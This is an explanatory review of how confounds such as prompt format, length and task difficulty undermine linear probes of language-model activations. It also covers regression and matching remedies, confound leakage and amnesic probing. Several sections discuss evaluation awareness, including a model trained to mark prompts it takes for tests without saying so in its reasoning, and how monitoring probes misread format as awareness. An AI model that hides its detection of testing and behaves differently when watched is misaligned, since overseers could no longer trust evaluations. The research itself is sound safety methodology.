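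These controls were too weak for that conclusion. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) separated them from the user requests with an AUROC of 0.993, using a classifier based on word counts. The word "choices" indicated a test prompt, while "write" and "me" indicated a user request. Noël warns against comparing this score directly with the probe's, because the classifier was trained on these labels and the probe was not. The result does show that almost anything correlated with format will separate the two classes.

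Random directions score about 0.5 on average even on a badly confounded test set, because reversing a direction that scores 0.7 gives one that scores 0.3. An average near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the test set is free of confounds. The spread of the scores is more informative, especially if the researcher may pick the best layer and either sign.

Noël measured how well meaningless directions perform with that freedom. For each of 204 similar published question pairs, he randomly chose which answer to subtract from the other, so that the average difference no longer represented "being tested". For the smallest and largest of four Qwen2.5 models, such directions typically reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72. Across the four models, their margin over 0.5 was 70–116% of the margin an earlier study had reported for the real direction. Nguyen and colleagues' 0.816 is higher, but it comes from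 a much larger model with more layers to choose from, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two variables by collecting prompts for all four combinations of context and format:

| | Benchmark format | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations |
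| Deployment | ShareGPT requests that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

Most earlier datasets contain only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where context and format always agree, so a probe gets the same score whether it reads context or format. Testing the probe on the other two cells, where context and format disagree, shows which one it reads.

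Devbunova matched the benchmark questions and user requests for length, since their medians differed (248 and 113 characters). She divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of both from each bin, which gave her 1,076 prompts of each kind. She matched only these two groups, so the dialogue lines remained shorter and the rewritten requests slightly longer.

She then fitted logistic regressions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, and the second probe on all four cells. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each labelled "evaluation" at layer 24:

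| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's predictions followed format almost perfectly. In the two cells where format and context disagree, its accuracy averaged less than 3%, far below chance. Results were nearly the same at the other layers tested.

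When DeepSeek-V3 gave user requests a formal, academic tone without changing their structure, the standard probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation", so it was responding to the template rather than the tone. DeepSeek-V3 had also filled in an answer in some of the benchmark-style rewrites. The probe labelled 55–70% of the rewritten requests "evaluation" with these answers left in, and 94–95% with them removed.

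The result shows that when a probe is trained to distinguish benchmarks from chat, as is common, a near-perfect score on those two cells is no evidence that the model represents being tested. It doesn't directly refute the probe of Nguyen and colleagues, whose training pairs all had the same format.

### Whether the second probe recognises the source

Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to recognise four kinds of text and memorised a label for each. All the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts do. She trained the probe on 80% of the prompts from each cell and tested it on the other 20%, so the test included no new sources.

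The probe's 100% accuracy on dialogue lines makes this explanation more likely. The opening line of a conversation, with no question attached, gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. Devbunova calls this cell an approximation. A perfect detector of evaluation awareness might well label such lines "deployment", so a probe that matches the assigned label on every one has probably learned to recognize MuTual's style.

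She also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. These are evaluation prompts in free-form text, like the dialogue lines, but from sources that neither probe had seen. Both probes labelled all of them "deployment". Harmful requests may read like messages from real users, but the result does not support the idea that the second probe had learned context in general.

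She could run an easy control on her existing data. The four cells can be split into two pairs by context, by format, or by an arbitrary grouping that puts benchmark questions with ordinary user requests and dialogue lines with rewritten requests. A linear rule can usually fit any labels on four well-separated clusters, so a new probe trained on the arbitrary grouping might also score highly. If it did, recognising the sources would be enough to explain the second probe's results. This control adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task by assigning arbitrary labels to datasets instead of words.

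Ruling out source recognition requires more datasets. With ten benchmarks and ten collections of user requests, each in both formats, a researcher could train a probe on eight of each and test it on the remaining two of each. Passing all the prompts through the same rewriting model would keep DeepSeek-V3's style from distinguishing one combination of source and format. School science would still be more common in the benchmarks, and help with email more common in the user requests. Controlling for topic as well requires keeping the task the same and changing only the situation.

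### Pairs that differ only in the framing

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt has wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the resulting direction separated benchmark prompts from user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

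Only the training pairs were matched. The test prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ in topic, style and length. They argue that a direction from matched pairs is unlikely to reflect such surface features. The direction could not have been fitted to those features using the pairs, but a direction can correlate with format without being fitted to it, as Noël's meaningless directions did. An AUROC of 0.7 is within the range he found for those directions, although he used other models and another test set. Heidari and colleagues did find that their direction outperformed random ones.

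Even when the tasks are perfectly matched, a direction can depend on the wording that marks each condition. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then applied all 36 combinations to the same tasks. Two directions computed from different tasks but the same combination had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For different combinations, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The directions have something in common, but much of each one is specific to its wording.

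The wording also affected whether larger models scored higher on such probes, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Across four Qwen2.5 models, probe scores correlated positively with model size in 21 of Noël's 36 combinations and negatively in the other 15, with correlations ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. He estimates that comparing models reliably requires about nine combinations, even on a charitable assumption about how much the models differ.

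On the other side, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that rewriting the format of prompts hardly changed the AUROC of its probes, and concludes that the probes were not responding to surface framing. The strength of this evidence depends on which prompts were rewritten. In Devbunova's experiment, the standard probe scored the rewritten user requests above its threshold and the dialogue lines below it, so its AUROC for separating these two cells can be at most about 0.055. That reversal appeared because format and context did not match. Rewriting tests and user requests in the same way would not cause a reversal, because their topics and sources would still differ.

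### A label from the model itself

All these studies label a prompt by its source, which is a poor guide to what the model registers. A user request written as a multiple-choice question looks like a test. If a model took it for one, the model would be evaluation-aware in the relevant sense and a probe that detected this would be correct, but Devbunova's scoring would count the detection as an error. Format is therefore both a confound and one of the cues from which a model could infer that it is being tested.

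Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, obtained a label from the model instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested whether probes fitted to the original model could predict the sign from the trained model's activations before the sign appeared. They scored each dataset separately, so a probe could not succeed by distinguishing benchmarks from chat.

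The best of ten probes had a median AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.661 across four datasets, measured just before the model began reasoning. A direction based on a contrast between user and evaluator, similar to the one Heidari and colleagues used, scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on three of the datasets, no better than guessing. It scored 0.931 on the fourth, a set of reasoning tasks called BBH. But BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

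These results suggest that much of the earlier probes' success came from differences between datasets. However, the results come from only one specially trained model, and the sign is an imperfect label. It appeared more often on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but slightly less often on prompts where that model had remarked on the intent behind the test.

Researchers can use the same model to separate format from awareness. With a system prompt that said nothing about evaluation, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions. When Donnelly and colleagues added a statement that this was not an evaluation, the figure fell to 0.1%, although the questions and their format stayed the same. On HarmBench, stating that it *was* an evaluation raised the figure from 5.0% to 94.3%. The output of a probe for awareness should follow these changes, while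 a probe for format should give MMLU questions the same label in both conditions. Because a probe could also detect the added sentence itself, the researcher should vary its wording and test on wordings absent from the probe's training data.

### Truth and negation

Probes for whether a statement is true ran into a similar problem earlier. In 2023, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that such probes do not generalise to negated statements. This could happen if the training data contains only sentences without "not", like the earlier example "Paris is in France". A probe trained on them could be detecting either whether the sentence is true or whether its un-negated claim is correct, because the two always match. Context and format matched in the same way in Devbunova's first two cells.

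Negated sentences distinguish a probe that tracks the truth of the whole sentence from one that tracks the truth of the un-negated claim. The second probe will label "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Spain" as false. It will get every negated sentence wrong, with an AUROC of 0, even though it decodes real geographical knowledge. A probe that has learned to associate "Paris" with "France" would fail in the same way.

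*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. To test this, the study trains probes on affirmative statements about six topics and evaluates them on the negations of those statements, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This keeps the facts constant and changes only the syntax. The study counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold. A score of 0.55 would show that the probe had not simply learned the un-negated claim, but it would be poor evidence for a direction that represents truth.

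Doing without labels does not solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth by consistency alone. It takes a question $q$ with the answer "yes" ($q^+$) and with the answer "no" ($q^-$), and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(p(q^+) + p(q^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(q^+),\, p(q^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second rules out giving 0.5 to both. A probe that tracks truth satisfies both conditions, but so can a probe that tracks any other yes-or-no property $h(q)$ of the question, such as whether it mentions France. Setting $p(q^+) = h(q)$ and $p(q^-) = 1 - h(q)$ also gives a loss of exactly zero. If a probe can read these values from the activations, the loss does not favor truth over $h(q)$. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that unsupervised methods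 of this kind find whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be the model's knowledge.

### Why a probe uses features it doesn't need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a max-margin probe can rely on format even when the activations encode the target perfectly. Max-margin classifiers place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained long enough without a penalty on large weights.

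The argument has five steps:

1. Split the activation into features $z_p$ that depend on the target and other features $z_m$. Let $y$ be the label, +1 or −1, and suppose that a clean probe $w \cdot z_p$ classifies every training example correctly.
2. Scale $w$ so that the examples nearest the boundary have $y\,(w \cdot z_p) = 1$. Their distance from the boundary is then $1/\lVert w \rVert$.
3. Suppose that the other features also predict the label for these nearest examples, so that some unit vector $u$ gives $y\,(u \cdot z_m) \ge \delta > 0$. They need not predict it for any other example.
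4. Tilt the probe slightly towards $u$, with $t$ as the size of the tilt:

$$\sqrt{1-t^2}\,(w \cdot z_p) + t\,\lVert w \rVert\,(u \cdot z_m).$$

The weights have the same length as before. For the nearest examples, the first term shrinks by about $t^2/2$, while the second adds at least $t\,\lVert w \rVert\,\delta$. When $t$ is small, the gain exceeds the loss.

5. All other examples were further from the boundary, so a small enough tilt leaves them further away than the clean probe's nearest examples were. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, and training will not choose the clean one.

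Suppose a tense feature is 3 for past and −3 for present in most sentences, but 1 and −1 in a few hard ones. A second feature, length, is 0.5 for long sentences and −0.5 for short ones. Length is unrelated to tense overall, but the hard past-tense sentences happen to be long and the hard present-tense ones short. A probe that uses only tense makes no errors and has a margin of 1. The max-margin probe gives length half as much weight as tense and has a margin of 1.12. It also makes no errors on the training data, but it would misclassify a hard past-tense sentence with a length value of −3.

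Kumar and colleagues show only that the probe gives some weight to the other features, so it may still use the target. Their proof also assumes that the two kinds of feature occupy separate coordinates, an assumption that real activations seldom satisfy. But their result does affect how to interpret a probe's failure on new wording. Devbunova's standard probe could have learned to use format even if Llama's activations encoded context perfectly, so its failure is not evidence that they encode it poorly. She acknowledges this limit and does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent.

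The proof also suggests which examples to add. In the invented case, one hard past-tense sentence with a length value of −0.5 would make the tense-only probe the best one again. A thousand easy, short past-tense sentences would not help, because none of them lies near the boundary.

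## Matching and regression as ways to remove a confound

A researcher who cannot collect new examples can still try to remove a confound if she has measured it. Suppose the past-tense sentences in the invented set of 1,000 tend to be longer, and she has counted the words in each sentence. She can keep only a subset in which both tenses have the same distribution of lengths. She can also subtract the part of the activations that length predicts. Or she can leave the activations unchanged and test whether adding them improves a classifier that already takes length as an input.

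### Three remedies on four sentences

She matches the sentences by binning them by length and keeping equal numbers of past and present in each bin, as Devbunova did with her prompts. If 400 past-tense sentences are long and 100 are short, while 100 present-tense sentences are long and 400 are short, guessing tense from length is right 80% of the time. Keeping 100 sentences of each combination lowers this to 50%, but leaves her with only 400 of the 1,000 sentences. Past and present sentences can still differ in length within a bin, and narrower bins usually mean discarding more sentences.

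Regression keeps all the sentences and changes the activations:

1. Divide the sentences into training and test sets.
2. For each coordinate $j$ of the activation, fit a straight line in the length $c$ to the training sentences. Its slope is

$$\hat\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)(h_{ij} - \bar h_j)}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2},$$

and its intercept is $\hat\alpha_j = \bar h_j - \hat\beta_j \bar c$.

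3. Subtract the line from every sentence, using the same slope and intercept for the test set:

$$\tilde h_{ij} = h_{ij} - \hat\alpha_j - \hat\beta_j c_i.$$

4. Train and test the probe on these remainders, called residuals.

The third remedy, as in conditional probing, subtracts the score of a classifier that has only the length from the score of one that has both the length and the activations. The subtraction is essential. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) warn in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that merely adding the confound to a decoder's inputs does not control for it, because the resulting score includes whatever the confound contributes.

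Four invented sentences and a single coordinate are enough to try all three. The coordinate is half the number of words in the sentence, plus 1 for past tense or minus 1 for present tense.

| Tense | Words | Activation | Value on the fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Present | 8 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Past | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Past | 12 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Matching keeps the two sentences of eight words, and the activation distinguishes them. After regression, the residuals distinguish the same two sentences but not the other two, so a probe would get three of the four right on average. A probe given only length would also get three right on average, and one given both length and the activation would get all four. Matching, regression and the comparison with length alone all show that the activation carries information about tense beyond length.

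Matching and regression give different estimates of how much tense affects the activation. Each word adds 0.5 to the activation, but the fitted slope is 0.75 because the longer sentences are also the past-tense ones. The regression therefore removes some of the effect of tense along with the effect of length.

### Prompt length and code correctness

Di Cicco (2026) used regression to remove prompt length as a confound in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. He gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 444 programming tasks and saved its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it had written any code. A linear probe then predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The model passed on 40% of the tasks. He repeated the analysis on 50 random splits, choosing the layer and fitting the regressions on the training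 tasks alone.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 |
| Activations after removing prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The probe kept about 90% of its margin over chance after prompt length was regressed out. Even without the regression, we would know that length could not fully explain the probe's performance, because a probe that used only length would have scored about 0.66. The regression also shows that the probe can perform almost as well without length, presumably because other information in the activations predicts much the same failures.

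Di Cicco's claim that residualising separates the part of a signal that the covariate can account for from the part that is the representation's own is too strong, because he removed only one covariate and left in task difficulty. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers. If the tiers were equal in size and the model passed 80%, 35% and 5% of the tasks in them (invented rates that match the overall pass rate), the tier alone would have an AUROC of about 0.85. A probe that recognised hard problems could then score 0.842 without any information about this model's abilities.

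He could test this with his existing data by scoring the probe within each tier. A text classifier trained on the prompts would be another useful comparison. The result also comes from a single model, and the published intervals of about 0.01 reflect only the variation between splits of the same 444 tasks.

### What a straight line leaves behind

On the training data, the residuals have exactly zero correlation with length, but correlation measures only linear relationships. For example, a coordinate might have the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 on sentences of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 words. The best-fitting line is flat, at a height of 2, so the regression subtracts 2 from every value and leaves the U-shaped pattern intact. If only the shortest and longest sentences are in the past tense, a linear probe can still use length to predict tense.

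Real activations are likely to contain such curves, since a neuron that switches on above some threshold responds nonlinearly to length. A *linear* probe's ability to use them depends on how the labels vary with length. If the share of past-tense sentences rises linearly with length, a coordinate that depends only on length is useless to a least-squares probe after the regression, but it may still help if the share levels off or rises and then falls.

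If a coordinate varies more among long sentences than among short ones, a nonlinear probe can still use the absolute value of the residual as a clue to length. Snoek and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and suggest using nonlinear models to remove the confound too. A researcher can fit a curve instead of a line, or subtract the average activation of each length bin.

She can also check how well the removal worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares regression with two kinds of balancing, dropping examples from the larger group and repeating examples from the smaller one. For each method, the study tests whether the brain scans still predict the confounds, sex and recruitment site, and whether the confounds still predict drinking. To check activations for leftover length, she needs a nonlinear predictor, because a linear one will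 find almost nothing even if a nonlinear relationship remains. If she repeats examples, she also needs a grouped split that keeps copies of the same example together.

Di Cicco fitted three nonlinear models to prompt length, and none had a higher AUROC than the logistic regression. This suggests that the probability of failure only rises or only falls with length. It does not show that the relation is linear, because AUROC depends only on how cases are ranked.

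### Reaction time in the brain scanner

Neuroscientists have argued about these remedies for more than a decade. In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) scanned people who were following one of two rules for responding to what they saw. Results from a decoder suggested that the prefrontal cortex represented the rules, but a conventional comparison of average activity showed no such effect. When Todd and colleagues controlled for differences in reaction time, the decoder could no longer distinguish the rules.

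Reaction time matters because the signal that scanners measure often increases with the time spent on a task. The two rules were equally hard on average, but this did not balance difficulty within each person. Neuroskeptic (2013), in *fMRI*, explains this with the example of people who imagine apples and bananas. Some find apples harder and others find bananas harder, so the differences cancel in a group average. A decoder fitted to each person separately can use the difference in effort in either direction. Its accuracy is above chance in both cases, so the effect does not cancel when the researcher averages the accuracies.

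The same could happen with language models. Suppose past-tense sentences are longer than other sentences in half the novels and shorter in the other half, so that length is balanced across the whole dataset. If a researcher fits a separate probe to each novel and averages the scores, every probe can still use length to predict tense. She has to match length within each set of data she fits a probe to, which here means within each novel.

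Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, tried two ways of removing reaction time from their own data and found that reaction time had a negligible effect on the decoding of rules. The studies used different data, so both may be right. Another explanation, from Snoek and colleagues, is that Todd and colleagues' form of regression could have lowered the decoder's accuracy too much.

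### Brain size and gender

Snoek and colleagues tested both balancing and regression on structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. They decoded gender and treated brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6, as the confound. Brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 score (a measure of classification performance) of 0.81 when estimated from grey matter and 0.78 when estimated from white matter, compared with 0.5 for chance. Since brain size was also visible in the scans, removing it should have lowered the decoder's score.

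Snoek and colleagues first dropped participants until the correlation was no longer significant, which left 117 people for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for the white-matter one. Scores often rose despite the smaller samples, because the dropped participants were harder to classify than those who remained. In a simulated dataset, chosen from 1,000 because it showed the effect most clearly, balancing raised performance from 0.589 to 0.801, and the classifier got 75% of the rejected examples wrong. Snoek and colleagues conclude that post hoc balancing inflates the score. Their preprint extends the criticism to balancing planned in advance, but the abstract of the version published in 2019 mentions only post hoc balancing.

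This conclusion deserves some caution. Suppose an activation rises with past tense and falls with length, and past-tense sentences are longer. The two effects partly cancel, so long past-tense sentences and short present-tense ones are hard to classify. Matching on length mostly discards those sentences, which raises the score. The higher score is correct for sentences of equal length but too optimistic for the original 1,000. Snoek and colleagues consider such masking but reject it as an explanation because the discarded examples were harder to classify. However, masking would produce the same pattern. Researchers who match should therefore say which population their score applies to.

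Regression biased accuracy in the opposite direction. Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets pushed accuracy below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones. In simulations on random data with 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target, accuracy fell to 0%.

When a confound matches the target perfectly, regressing it out of the whole dataset gives the two classes the same average on every feature. If past-tense examples are above that average on a feature in the training set, they must therefore be below it in the test set. The decoder learns the training pattern and applies it to the test set, so its predictions are systematically wrong even when the features contain no signal.

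Fitting the regression on the training set alone, as in the steps above, solved the problem. Accuracy on simulated random data stayed at chance for every strength of confound, and accuracy on real scans fell but stayed above chance. Other researchers have adopted the procedure. *Family lexicon*, for instance, uses it to remove the effect of the length of people's and places' names from brain recordings. Di Cicco also fitted his regressions this way, so his 0.842 does not have this bias.

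### Removal that leaks the label

Even when the regression is fitted only on the training set, it can still leak information about the confound into the features, where a nonlinear decoder can use it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, trained a decision tree, which classifies by a series of thresholds, to predict whether a bank's customers would subscribe to a deposit. Its AUROC was 0.75. They then treated the target itself as the confound and regressed it out of every feature. This should have destroyed the prediction, but the AUROC rose to 0.98.

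To test whether the regression had uncovered a hidden signal, they shuffled every feature among the customers, which removed any relation to the target. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features before the regression and 0.99 after it, so the information must have come from the regression.

Regression can leak the confound into the corrected features because correcting a test example requires that example's value of the confound. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other. Regressing out the group subtracts its average, so the values become −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second. Both groups now average zero and a linear rule finds no difference, but a decision tree can identify the group of every example with a few thresholds. Skewed continuous features can leak in a similar way.

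Hamdan and colleagues tested ten public datasets, removing the target itself as if it were a confound. Performance rose in eight datasets for decision trees, in seven for random forests and small neural networks, and in none for linear models. Removing real confounds can also inflate performance. A random forest diagnosed attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people, with an AUROC of 0.71. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised this to 0.86. With only depression removed, the forest reached 0.84 on shuffled speech features, so its diagnoses relied largely on depression scores.

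Linear probes on activations are probably safe from this leakage, though Hamdan and colleagues do not rule it out for linear models. Neural-network probes are at risk, and so are nonlinear probes on the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder. Most of those entries are zero for any given text, and the regression turns each zero into $-\hat\alpha_j - \hat\beta_j c_i$, from which one can calculate the length exactly.

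A score that rises after a confound is removed may indicate leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a small rise after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to leakage. Shuffling the features before the regression is a quick test for leakage, but Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that rules it out for certain. Comparing predictors with and without the activations as input avoids the problem because it leaves the activations unchanged.

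### When the target causes the supposed confound

Suppose the researcher notices that her past-tense sentences contain more verbs ending in "-ed", and regresses this ending out of the activations. The probe falls to chance. She might conclude that it had only been detecting a confound, but that depends on how the three variables are connected. Two arrangements are possible for a variable that goes with tense:

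- **tense ← source → activations.** Past-tense sentences come from novels and present-tense ones from manuals. The source determines both the tense and the style that the activations reflect. Removing the source is right, because the activations never carried tense itself.
- **tense → verb ending → activations.** The writer's choice of tense determines the ending, and the network reads the tense from the ending. Removing the ending deletes the signal she was looking for.

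The probe's scores before and after removal could be identical in the two cases, so she cannot use them to determine which one she is in. She has to know how the texts were produced. Sometimes it is enough to know the order of events. For example, the correctness of a program cannot have caused the length of the prompt, because the prompt came first.

Whether to remove the "-ed" ending as a confound also depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to show that the network represents tense in a form that covers "went" as well as "walked", removing the ending is reasonable. Snoek and colleagues make a similar point about schizophrenia and substance abuse, either of which can be the target or the confound depending on the study.

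In a third arrangement, removing the supposed confound creates a relation between variables that were unrelated. For example, a model might write long answers when a question is hard or when the user asks for detail, even though hard questions are no more likely than easy ones to come with such a request. Among the long answers, the easy questions will mostly be those with a request for detail. If a researcher matches easy and hard questions by answer length, a probe that detects the request can then predict difficulty, which it could not do in the full data. Statisticians call a variable that two others both influence, such as answer length here, a collider. Variables that arise after the target, such as the model's answer, are most likely to cause this problem.

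### Confounds that nobody measured

Matching, regression and comparison with a baseline all need a value of the confound for every example. They can't account for a variable that nobody recorded, unless it happens to correlate with one that was measured. They also account only partly for a confound that is measured badly. If the recorded difficulty of a task correlates at 0.8 with its true difficulty, a linear regression on the recorded values leaves $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of the variance in true difficulty unexplained.

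A single unmeasured confound could account for all of Di Cicco's probe score of 0.842 only if it predicted correctness at least that well by itself. Prompt length predicts correctness far less well, but difficulty might predict it well enough, and several weaker variables could together account for the score.

Assigning the target at random, as with the birth years of the invented people, is the only protection that doesn't require a list of possible confounds. Researchers can randomize facts that they teach the model and instructions that they add to a prompt, but not whether a sentence is true or whether a model will solve a given problem.

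## Whether a decodable variable is used by the network

Suppose the tense probe has passed every comparison so far. It beats probes on untrained copies of the model and a classifier given the same words, it works on verbs and sources absent from its training data, and past and present sentences are equally long. The researcher can reasonably claim that training made tense easy to decode from these activations. But she still doesn't know whether the model's later layers use it. To find out, she has to look at what the model does, preferably after changing the activations.

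### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the task used only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A second version used the same number of pairs, but with mixed tenses. They then probed both networks on sentences in both tenses, using different verbs to train and test the probe.

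For one type of recurrent network, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-only training and 82.9% after mixed training, against a chance level of 50%. Much of the decoded information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors were randomly initialized instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%.

The past-only data probably included some examples in other tenses, because the automatic tense labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues had a network decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

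A language model is less likely to carry such useless information, because almost any property of a text helps predict the next word, and tense certainly does. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the directions that the probe found when it predicts the next word.

### Probe scores and grammar in 32 models

If language models use the grammar that probes find in them, models with higher probe scores might be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models. Its main probe predicts the links between the words of a sentence, such as the link from a verb to its subject, and its score is the share of links it gets right. The paper measured the models' own grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

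The probe's score explained about 5% of the variance in BLiMP accuracy (adjusted R-squared 0.049, p = 0.117), and two other syntactic probes did no better. The relation was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "herself" with the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result, because a control probe trained on a task unrelated to syntax also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon.

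They conclude that probing does not predict grammatical performance at all, but these figures don't support so strong a conclusion. They correspond to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation must exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so a modest relation may well exist without reaching significance.

Their results for individual sentences are more damaging. For four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs, they checked whether the probe found the link that matters for the pair. In three of the sets, the probe's success matched the model's success on the pair in only 40–60% of cases for most models, about as often as two coin tosses agree. But they did not change any activations, so their results don't show whether the models ignore the links or use them along with much other information.

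### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the more direct approach of deleting a property from BERT's activations. If $\hat w$ is a probe's list of weights, scaled to length one, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

is the activation without its component along the probe's direction. A single deletion is not enough, so they repeated it:

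1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove its directions from all activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and continue until a new probe does hardly better than guessing the commonest label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations.
5. Compare the result with removing equally many random directions.

The last step matters because any large deletion does damage. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and its word predictions were 94% correct before the removal. (BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why this figure is so high.)

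| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
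| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points, the largest drop for any property, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, so little of the drop can be attributed to grammatical relations themselves. The clearest evidence of use is for part of speech, where removing its directions did far more damage than removing random ones. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm.

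Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. They compared only six properties, so only a very strong correlation could have been statistically significant. Their result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a property can be decodable without being important for word prediction.

The table covers only BERT's last layer, after which the model does little except choose a word. BERT might have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing information about phrase boundaries hurt prediction most in layers 5 to 7.

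The method also removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information (12 classes) from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers recovered most of it. The later layers had evidently rebuilt it from something the deletion left behind.

### Refitting the probe after removal

Deleting one direction from a network's activations and measuring the change in performance is not enough to show whether the network needs a variable. Many researchers stop there, taking a large drop as evidence that the network needed the variable and no drop as evidence that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number activation to show why neither conclusion follows. Suppose a network writes a variable $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting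 that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy. The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second, although $y$ is still available in both cases.

Jiang trained small networks on formal tasks. One task, Parity, was to track whether a string had contained an odd number of ones so far, and another was to track how many brackets were open. Deleting one direction left a newly fitted probe within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the same deletion reduced the network's accuracy by almost a third, although the number of open brackets was still perfectly decodable.

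On Parity and a task about reordering three objects, deleting one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Repeatedly removing directions, as in *Amnesic Probing*, reduced their accuracy above chance by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

The probes in these tasks were trained to decode the answer that the network had to give, usually from the last layer. The network must have been using the answer there, so the small drops from single deletions were false negatives. This makes the experiments a good test of the method, but they don't show that language models use the many other variables that probes can decode from them.

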